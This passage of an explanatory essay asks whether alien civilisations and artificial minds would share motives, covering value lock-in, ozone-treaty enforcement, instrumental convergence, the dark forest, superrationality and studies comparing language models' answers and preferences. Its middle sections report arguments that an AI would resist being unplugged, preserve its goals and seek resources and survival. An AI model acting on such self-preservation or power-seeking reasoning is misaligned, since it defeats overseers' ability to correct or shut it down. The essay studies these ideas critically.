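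A working mind is harder to keep faithful to its values because it has to learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could restart a fresh copy of the original whenever an important decision came up. It could also brief several copies differently and let them argue, frequently reset systems that do routine work, or have many AI systems vote. If each of 11 systems had an independent 1% chance of drifting into the wrong decision, a majority would do so only about once in two billion decisions.

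Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. History is discouraging, since Hitler's Reich was meant to last a thousand years and lasted 12. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes of collapse might not apply. A world government would have no foreign invaders, automated soldiers would not join a coup, and AI rulers would not die and leave the succession open. They are cautious about the last point and cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. An institution that already dominated the world could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or leaving to settle space.

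Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it, and they say nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI the intended values. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by halting technological progress and even philosophy. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

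Holden Karnofsky, who relied on a similar idea in his "most important century" essays, is less confident. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The Forethought argument is much more detailed, but it also has a gap, because learning can change the copies' values. Voting removes random errors, but if all the copies discover the same argument for abandoning the founders' policy, they will vote for the change together. An institution could guard against this by forbidding its police to think about certain subjects, but that restriction may make them bad at catching offenders who don't share it.

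*Until the stars burn out* applies the instability of instrumental goals to AI. If an AI maintains some state of affairs only as a means to something else, it should become more willing to abandon that state as it gets smarter. A ban on contact would therefore be safest if its enforcers held non-contact as a final goal.

The largest problem for a galaxy-wide motive is that lock-in works for almost any values. If a thousand civilisations each locked in whatever they valued when they invented AI, the result would be a thousand permanent policies, and those of unusual civilisations would last as long as the others. Finnveden and colleagues name alien civilisations as the most likely thing to disrupt a locked-in society. Lock-in could make the whole Galaxy uniform only if one civilisation's enforcers arrived everywhere before the others became strong enough to resist. The long head start Hair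 describes would then be very useful. At a hundredth of the speed of light, enforcers could cross 100,000 light years in ten million years, plus the time they spent building more of themselves on the way.

### A ban that every country accepted

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the closest thing humans have to a universal rule. In 2009 it became the first United Nations treaty that every member state had ratified.

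Countries could join the Montreal Protocol for different reasons. Some were mainly worried about skin cancer. The treaty also restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, and a fund set up in the early 1990s pays developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. A government that cared little about ozone could still want the trade and the money. The countries agreed on an instrumental goal, and enforcement and payment supported that agreement.

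One of the banned chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing it, and by then governments worldwide were reporting almost no production. Old foam still leaked the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline gradually.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues estimated in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. The amount in the atmosphere was still falling, but since 2012 only about half as fast as before. They concluded that somebody was probably making the chemical again. Differences between measuring stations suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

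Later that year the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. It was cheap and worked well. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind and found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That rise accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The origin of the rest remained uncertain, partly because few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

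China had ratified the treaty, and its government responded with inspections and prosecutions. Two papers in *Nature* in 2021 reported that global emissions in 2019 were about a quarter lower than in the preceding years and back to roughly their level before the increase, and that eastern China accounted for a large part of the fall.

The episode suggests that enforcement can work but that unanimity is hard to achieve. Every government had accepted the rule, but some of the people they governed broke it because it was profitable. Enforcement worked only after several years of illegal emissions, and some of the gas remains in foam that will leak for decades.

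The investigators also had advantages that galactic police might lack. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere within a year or two, so a station in Hawaii can detect emissions from a factory across the Pacific. A narrow radio beam aimed at one planet may pass nowhere near a monitor. Because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas, the treaty could succeed despite a few thousand tonnes of illegal emissions. By contrast, an inspector who discovered an illegal message to Earth could punish the sender but could not overtake the message.

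## Whether reason leads all minds to the same ends

Police and treaties can make civilisations behave alike only within their reach, but reason might do so without any contact. Two civilisations that have never met would presumably both discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because anyone who thinks correctly about numbers can work it out. If thinking correctly about what to do also led to a single result, minds with no shared history might end up with the same motive, or at least the same policy.

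Reason could lead all minds to agree on the means every agent needs, the ends a rational agent would adopt, or the best response to a situation all agents face.

### Means that serve almost any end

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot places no value on its own existence, but it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess while unplugged. It will want more computers and energy because these help it to play. It will also protect its goal, just as an agent that loves books would not want to become one that burns them.

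Omohundro also expects such systems to remove inconsistencies from their own preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. These preferences form a loop, much like the majority's preferences in Condorcet's voting cycle. Business competition and natural selection put pressure only on inconsistencies that competitors are currently exploiting. A system that could redesign itself would look for all of them, unless the search took too many resources.

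Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve its final goals across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists surviving, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of other stars to build stronger defences. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using more resources to check that it had made 32.

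The thesis is limited to "many" agents, and Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions. An agent might choose to value revenge so that others are afraid to harm it. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they are willing to deal with it. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. Bostrom is less worried than Omohundro about inconsistency, since an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker.

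In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. It requires them to take the means to the goals they have, so an agent that has dropped a goal isn't irrational for no longer pursuing it. This seems right about the agent after the change. Before the change, though, the agent still has the goal and can foresee that dropping it would make it less likely to be achieved, which looks like a good reason to keep it.

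Even if every agent shared all five instrumental goals, their final goals could differ as much as before. They might not get on any better either, because wanting the same thing can cause conflict, as when two drivers want the same parking space.

### How much instrumental reason settles

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth trying to get. Having a billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes a lot of time and usually fails. Similarly, resources could be useful to almost every agent without being worth the effort of acquiring them.

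Gallow tests the stronger claim with an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. We have no reason to expect her to like any outcome more than another, and we can't infer from how much she likes one outcome how much she likes the others. If Sia has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. If she has more than two, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, but the effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, she chooses among three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

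He does find some support for Bostrom. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose the first prize. That gives three possible outcomes, because she may care about whether her desires change as well as about the prize. If we know equally little about how much she likes each outcome, each has a one in three chance of being her favourite. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so the chance that she keeps them is two in three.

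Sia also tends to keep her options open, for much the same reason. If somebody offers her 20 prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one, there is a 95% chance that her favourite is not the first, so she will probably wait. But keeping her options open can mean risking death. In another game Gallow describes, Sia can either choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to choose roulette, because more of the possible plans begin with it. Gallow finds no general tendency for Sia to seek survival, intelligence, technology or resources.

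One of Gallow's proofs bears directly on unanimity. In a single decision with n options, Sia chooses each option with a probability of at least

1/2^(n − 1).

When a civilisation has three options, such as staying silent, sending a message or visiting, each has a probability of at least 25%, so none can have more than 50%. If ten civilisations had independent random desires, the chance that all would choose the same option would be at most about 0.1%.

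No real population has desires like these. Bostrom thinks that intelligent aliens would probably have motives related to food, injury, predators and offspring, because they evolved. Gallow's method also makes ordinary ambitions extremely rare. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible likes similar worlds about equally and prefers worlds with more steel, whereas how much Sia likes one world is unrelated to how much she likes another. If real goals usually work like the paperclip collector's, resources matter more than Gallow's results suggest. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument also depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, which he doesn't explain.

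### The same goals and opposite predictions

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane applies instrumental convergence to extraterrestrials. He thinks that we can know nothing about their ultimate goals, but that any advanced civilisation would want to survive and acquire resources. Materials from another star would cost more to transport than to produce at home, so the resource worth seeking from other stars is information. Lane concludes that advanced civilisations hide, send secret probes to study other planets, and do not spread widely. An empire of 100 planets would be 100 times easier to notice than a single one, and anyone who found one colony could probably locate the others.

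Bostrom starts from the same two instrumental goals and predicts almost the opposite. A superintelligence with no rivals would send out self-replicating probes and colonise everything within reach, because a single successful probe would gain many times the resources used to launch it. He accepts that his prediction may not hold for an agent that suspects it has powerful rivals, and Lane's civilisations all suspect this. Two civilisations could therefore share their instrumental goals, reason equally well, and still do opposite things because they disagree about whether they have powerful rivals.

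Lane claims that his theory avoids the usual objection to the zoo hypothesis, that a single civilisation could break the ban on contact. He expects only one advanced civilisation to be active in a region at a time, and he expects any civilisation that replaced it to have the same motives. But he only assumes that the motives would be the same. A newcomer would also want to survive, but it might decide that the best way was to settle a thousand planets.

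### Whether rational agents would want the same things

If reason settled our ends as well as our means, there would be much less room for such differences. The philosopher Michael Smith defended a version of this idea in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. On his account, we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Being fully rational means, roughly, having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and having thought everything through correctly.

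Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith does not adequately justify two claims on which his theory relies. The first is that statements about what we have reason to do can be true only if the desires of all fully rational creatures would converge. The second is that we can have "some confidence" that they would. Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, as it eventually did about slavery.

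Smith's theory depends on unanimity as much as the zoo hypothesis does. The philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined a successful criminal who has thought carefully about his life and has no desire to stop harming his victims. If such a person could be fully rational, the desires of rational agents would not converge, and on Smith's account there would be no moral fact that he ought to stop. Smith replied that the criminal must have made a mistake in his reasoning. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate.

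In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says that his book wrongly explained how we can use reason to criticise the things we want for their own sake. He now looks for a better explanation in the nature of agency.

Agreement between human beings is also poor evidence for agreement between species. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution has had an enormous influence on what people value, and that this is a problem for the view that there are truths about value independent of our attitudes. If evolution had nothing to do with those truths, it could have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence. If it did guide us towards them, we need to explain how, and a simpler explanation of why we love our children is that ancestors who loved theirs left more descendants.

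Smith's theory is not Street's main target, since he defines reasons in terms of what rational agents would want. But her argument weakens his evidence. Humans who argue about slavery start with much the same feelings about pain, fairness and family, because they have the same ancestors. When they agree, they may only have worked out what those feelings imply. Charles Darwin made a similar point in 1871, when he wrote that if humans lived as hive bees do, unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A civilisation descended from something like bees could reason perfectly well and never conclude that killing brothers is wrong.

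Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies to Street by considering what follows if pain is usually bad and what follows if it isn't. If it is, evolution led us towards a truth by making us dislike pain, and it didn't need to track moral truth to do so. If it isn't, our values may well be mistaken, but that problem doesn't depend on Darwin's theory. This reply may rescue the view that Street attacks, but it would still give us reason to expect agreement only with creatures that evolved to feel pain, or with minds that could learn in some other way that pain is bad.

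### Whether moral judgement has to motivate

Even if every intelligent mind discovered the same moral truths, they would share a motive only if recognising those truths made them want to act accordingly. Smith thinks the recognition and the motive are rationally connected. In *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Copp (1997) describes this connection as the "practicality requirement", which holds that someone who believes she is morally required to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Copp argues that Smith's defence of the requirement fails.

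If moral judgement does not have to motivate, a mind could sincerely believe that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, without making any mistake in its reasoning. We accept this for other kinds of rules. A historian can know which foods a religion forbids and have no desire to avoid them. Similarly, a thousand civilisations could share the belief that contacting Earth would be wrong without sharing a motive to refrain, and a few of them might contact us anyway.

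Even if Copp is wrong, the requirement allows exceptions. Irrational people can judge that something is wrong and not care, and a large population will include some of them. A moral motive may also lose to a stronger one, as when people break a diet they wanted to keep to.

### Intelligence with any final goal

Bostrom goes further with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and its intelligence would make it very good at counting them.

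The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate us without some desire. If Hume was right, learning moral facts would not by itself give the sand-counter a new goal. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The sand-counter's existing desire might be strong enough to override any motive that came from its beliefs, or it might never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it. Its mind might also be so strange that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires.

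He also distinguishes intelligence from a fuller kind of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future normally, except that he doesn't mind what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, and many people would agree, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example when scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Likewise, an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever else is needed to understand moral facts fully.

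Someone can reject this distinction by holding that intelligence includes moral understanding, as Pearce does when he argues that posthumans would refuse to simulate our history. But the disagreement is then partly about the meaning of "intelligence". A mind that was very good at planning but had no moral understanding could cross the Galaxy whether or not we called it intelligent.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It allows some goals to be much more common than others, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is easy to build in practice. A few combinations may not last, since an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would soon stop being intelligent. The thesis removes one reason to think that real minds must agree, but it does not show that they will disagree. Anyone who expects every advanced mind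 to be benevolent needs some other common cause, such as a shared origin.

### The dark forest

Fear might make civilisations behave alike even if they share no moral views. In his novel *The Dark Forest*, the Chinese writer Liu Cixin compares the universe to a forest at night, in which every civilisation is an armed hunter. Each hunter tries to stay silent and shoots anyone else it finds, however harmless they look.

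The argument assumes only that civilisations have survival as an instrumental goal. A civilisation that discovers a neighbour cannot tell whether the neighbour is friendly. Even a primitive neighbour may be dangerous, because its technology could improve enormously while messages are travelling between them. Lane adds that the usual ways of building trust would fail. Tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move, often leads rivals to cooperate. But one misunderstood move can start an endless series of reprisals, and the repeated messages would reveal the sender's location. The safest policy for a civilisation therefore seems to be to hide and to destroy any other civilisation it finds.

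Lane cites an analysis by Shehab Yasser which concludes that this policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no civilisation could do better by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. Even if that is right, peace can be an equilibrium too. Suppose two civilisations have found each other, and the payoffs to the one choosing a row are as follows.

| | The other leaves it alone | The other strikes |
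|---|---|---|
| Leaves the other alone | 3 | 0 |
| Strikes | 2 | 1 |

A successful strike is worth less than peace here because it uses resources and might reveal the attacker to somebody stronger. Each civilisation therefore does better by striking if it thinks the chance that the other will strike is above one half, and by keeping the peace if it thinks the chance is lower. Two civilisations with the same desire to survive and the same skill in reasoning could choose differently because one is more suspicious.

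If a successful strike were worth 4 instead of 2, striking would be better whatever the other side did, and the dark forest would follow. Lane believes the danger of waiting is great enough to justify that value. But he also says that no civilisation can be sure there isn't a more powerful one within range, which is a reason to avoid striking as well as speaking, unless the strike is untraceable.

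Lane accepts that most explanations of the silence based on alien behaviour have to apply to nearly every civilisation, but claims that the dark forest doesn't. He argues that if a single civilisation in the Galaxy believed in the dark forest, all the others would be living in one, whatever they believed. He is right that the argument tolerates trusting civilisations better than the zoo hypothesis does, and Brin's deadly probes scenario likewise needs only one paranoid species. However, the trusting civilisations would then be silent because they had been killed rather than out of fear.

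The hunter would also have to destroy a civilisation before anyone else heard it. If a civilisation starts broadcasting d light years from the nearest weapon, its signal takes d years to get there and the weapon takes at least d years to arrive, so it can broadcast for at least 2d years. If the nearest weapon is 10,000 light years away, that is at least 20,000 years of broadcasts, which keep spreading through the Galaxy after the civilisation has gone. Lane imagines probes throughout the Galaxy, each watching a region 100 light years in radius. A civilisation at the edge of such a region would still have at least 200 years, which is longer than humans have had radio. Only weapons stationed in or very near every promising system could keep the sky almost completely quiet, and Lane suggests sending further probes to the planets that seem to need watching.

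Earth's survival is another difficulty. Its atmosphere has contained oxygen for roughly two billion years, and distant astronomers could detect this sign of life. Lane suggests that a hunter would spare a living planet in order to learn from it, and destroy it only when its inhabitants became dangerous. One hunter might follow that policy, but among many frightened hunters, at least one would probably attack before the inhabitants became dangerous.

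### Superrationality

When each civilisation gains more by attacking than by keeping the peace, both attack and both end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that sufficiently rational players would escape it without communicating. With his payoffs, the player choosing a row receives the following:

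| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

The usual argument is that each player should defect. If the other cooperates, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3, and if the other defects, they get 1 instead of 0. But if both players follow this argument, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Hofstadter replied that if the problem has one rational answer, and both players are rational and know it, they will give the same answer. They will then get either 3 each or 1 each, so a player who realises this will cooperate. He called this reasoning superrationality.

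The players do not have to be certain of choosing alike. Let r be the probability that the other player's choice matches mine, whichever choice I make. If I cooperate, I can expect

3r + 0(1 − r) = 3r.

If I defect, I can expect

1r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperating has the higher expected value when 3r is greater than 5 − 4r, so r must be above 5/7, or about 71%. If r is 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If the other player is effectively tossing a coin, r is 50%, and cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

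This is how evidential decision theory evaluates the choice, because it treats my decision as evidence about the other player's. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because my choice cannot affect what the other player does, even though it may be evidence of it. To them, cooperating to get evidence that the other player cooperates is like refusing to see a doctor to get evidence that you are healthy. If the other player cooperates with probability p, p is the same whatever I decide. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting 1 + 4p, so defecting is always better by 1 + p.

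A defender of superrationality can answer that two players who reason this way get 3 each, while two causal decision theorists get 1 each. The causal decision theorist can accept this and still point out that either cooperating player would have got 5 by defecting. Philosophers have not settled the matter, so we cannot assume that all advanced civilisations would reason as Hofstadter hoped.

If they did, they would behave alike without wanting the same things. Each player in the dilemma wants a high payoff for itself, and one might spend it on temples and the other on telescopes. Bostrom says that an agent following evidential decision theory might decide to care about similar agents elsewhere in the universe, because its decision would be evidence that they had decided to care about it. He adds that it could get the same result by acting *as if* it cared, without changing its final goals.

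The players do need to reason alike, and to know that they do. Hofstadter tried the dilemma on 20 of his friends, many of whom thought about such problems for a living. Each friend made one choice, which was played against everyone else's. Six cooperated and 14 defected. The defectors earned 43 dollars each and the cooperators 15, while everyone would have earned 57 if they had all cooperated. Two friends picked at random had a 56% chance of having made the same choice, below the 71% needed to make cooperating worthwhile. Civilisations with separate origins might match even less often. A 90% chance of a match would make cooperating worthwhile, but one pair in ten would still disagree, which is far too many for the zoo hypothesis.

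Cooperation of this kind also depends on not knowing what the other player has done. Gallow shows this with a version of Sia who wants only paperclips and follows evidential decision theory. Yesterday, an infallible predictor gave her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would hand over one today, and nothing otherwise. If she doesn't know what it predicted, she hands one over, because doing so is evidence that she already has the 100. If she does know, handing one over gives her no new evidence, so she keeps it, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she expects to learn the prediction and cannot commit herself in advance, she would give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it, and end up with nine instead of none.

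A civilisation that keeps quiet because its silence is evidence of its neighbours' silence is in a similar position. Once it picks up a transmission from one of them, its own silence is no longer evidence that this neighbour is quiet. The neighbours it hasn't heard from may still give it a reason to stay silent, but that reason weakens with every message it receives.

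## Artificial minds: many designers, similar methods

If reason does not settle what every mind will want, an artificial mind's goals depend on who makes it and how. Developers have very different purposes, but their methods are much more alike, and a method that nearly all of them use could push many artificial minds toward the same motive even if nobody intended it.

### Counting possible minds

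Organisations want AI for different purposes, such as detecting fraud at a bank, piloting an army's drones or playing a convincing villain in a game. One public leaderboard listed more than 2,000 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots (Kim, Garg and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025).

The range of minds that could be built is far larger. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many possible ones. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used the size of this space to argue against claims about all minds. There could be as many as 2^1,000,000,000,000 minds that can be described in a trillion bits. A single exception would disprove a claim that all of them do something, whereas a single example would prove that at least one does. Human beings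 all have the same kind of brain, but two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Yudkowsky thought that people generalise about AI because they imagine themselves in its place.

The number is less impressive than it looks because it counts descriptions, not motives. Adding one bit that never affects what a mind does would double the count. A bigger problem is that nobody chooses a mind at random from the list. Published novels are almost all readable, even though almost every possible string of a million letters is gibberish. After MinibearRex (2012) reopened discussion of Yudkowsky's argument in *The Design Space of Minds in General*, one reader distinguished possible AIs from the far fewer that people could invent in the near future.

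The argument does refute the claim that a mind *must* be benevolent or must want to survive, because one possible counterexample is enough. To predict what real artificial minds will want, we need to know how people will make them. A type of mind could be extremely rare among possible minds and still be likely in practice. For example, somebody might make a cruel mind on purpose, or through a small mistake while trying to make a benevolent one.

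### Why developers might make similar minds

Most developers of language models work in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples and ratings until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Different developers' collections of writing overlap heavily, and many companies skip the first stage by starting from another developer's base model.

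Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, predicted in 2020 that economics would make advanced AI systems alike. He expected training a system to cost far more than running it, so whoever trained the first one could run many copies, and most other organisations would buy or license a copy instead of training their own. A government that distrusted foreign AI might still build its own, but it would probably imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be very expensive. Developers would also use their existing systems to help build new ones, which could make the new systems similar in character to the old ones. Smaller and more reckless groups would eventually be able to afford the technology, but Hubinger expected their systems to be weak compared with what others had by then.

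His main concern was whether AI systems would be aligned, meaning roughly that they would try to do what their developers intended. He thought advanced systems would probably be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. For example, if ten developers each have a 10% chance of producing a misaligned system and their results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one system is misaligned, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten are. If the developers share a method that either works for all of them or fails for all of them, both chances are 10%. Similarity between systems therefore makes it less likely that one will be a dangerous exception, but much more likely that all will be misaligned.

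One objection to Hubinger's argument is that developers may use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models on different data. Human brains, for example, are much alike, yet a child learns Finnish or Hindi depending on where they grow up. Hubinger's reply, a guess about systems that did not exist yet, was that fine-tuning for a particular job would mostly apply a general system to that job without changing its goals.

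Even exact copies can have conflicting aims if their goals refer to themselves. Two copies may both have the goal "that I keep running", but each wants a different outcome, so they are rivals when there is only one computer. A population of copies could therefore be more uniform in design than any human group and still consist entirely of rivals.

### Similar answers and similar mistakes

Since Hubinger wrote, researchers have been able to compare real models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page about success. Their main results cover 25 models, which each answered every request 50 times. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

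Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data, or training on text written by other models, might explain why different developers' models resemble each other, but they did not test this.

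Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, however original they are. They found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with the original figure of 61% for repeated answers from the same model. The ideas are still somewhat alike, but much less so than the first comparison suggested.

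They also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have learned the comparison from people. Neither paper measured how often people give the same answer. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, did compare models with people, and found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

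Even a habit this common is far from unanimous. If 15 models each gave one answer, and each independently had an 80.5% chance of mentioning a river, all of them would do so only about 4% of the time. The habit is also easy to weaken. Over all 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that could be classified. Instructions to be a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most language models would write, lowered that share to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were too unusual or unclear to classify.

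Shared mistakes are in some ways better evidence of a common cause than shared correct answers, because two good students will agree on most of an exam without copying. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement from random guessing |
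|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On the Helm questions, models from the same developer agreed about 2 percentage points more, while two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more than an average pair. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

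Random guessing is again a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who have never met may both think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A good examiner writes wrong answers that attract people who half know the subject, so half-competent models would agree even if they had learned from different books.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated judgement might affect job applicants. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of candidates as ranked by a language model. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case competent human judges working independently would have rejected many of them too. But the simulation shows how separate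 decision-makers can produce nearly the same outcome for someone without consulting each other or wanting that person to fail.

### Whether their preferences converge

Preferences are closer to motives than metaphors and exam answers are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two at a time and made it choose one.

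From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more strongly the model tends to choose it. Their method treats the utility of an outcome *x* as varying from one occasion to the next around an average μ(*x*), with a variance σ²(*x*). The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If *x*'s average is higher by one unit and each variance is a half, it is about 84%.

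More capable models' choices fitted this description better. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference loop. More capable models also had more similar utilities, including across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the utilities are similar because the models were trained on overlapping text. If so, the shared text would be a common cause of the models' preferences, with a stronger effect in larger models.

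A less interesting explanation for part of the trend is that weak models answer inconsistently. The researchers presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the option labelled A would appear to have no preference. Inconsistent answers make models' preferences look less similar than they are. If two models' true preferences have a correlation of 0.8 and noise accounts for half the variation in each model's measured preferences, the measured correlation will be only 0.4. If noise accounts for 5%, it will be 0.76. Measured preferences would therefore seem to converge as models improved, even if the similarity of their true preferences never changed.

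Two models can also be highly similar over 500 outcomes and still disagree completely about one of them. If they agree perfectly on 499 outcomes, but one model rates the last outcome two standard deviations above average and the other rates it two below, their correlation is still about 0.98. That single outcome might be the one that matters for a claim that every member of a population wants the same thing.

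The wording of a question can also change the result. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues say the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. When people's statements contradict their choices, economists usually trust the choices. Here, though, both the choices and the denial were answers to questions, with no lives at stake, so it is unclear which, if either, reveals what the model would try to bring about.

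Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility slightly more than 60% of the time. The preferences therefore carry over to some extent from one kind of question to another, but they are not very firm.

### Where developers' models disagree

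A test designed to find differences between models gives a different impression of how alike they are than one that averages over hundreds of easy comparisons. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve its costs. The model has to choose between doing what the user asks and protecting the business from a bad decision.

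Twelve models answered about 300,000 of these requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly the answer favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged on more than 70,000.

Some of the differences depended on which company made the model. Anthropic's Claude models more often gave priority to ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini to emotional depth, and the models from OpenAI and xAI to efficiency. On other values, such as social equity and personal growth, the pattern was more mixed. These proportions don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the requests to be difficult and made many of them harder by giving the user a strong opinion. But they do show that the models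 ranked conflicting values differently despite their overlapping training data.

Developers also try to create differences on purpose by publishing documents that describe how their models should behave. When Zhang and colleagues did their work, the only detailed public specification was OpenAI's Model Spec. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude. Both companies want their models to be honest and helpful, to refuse certain dangerous requests, and not to undermine human oversight.

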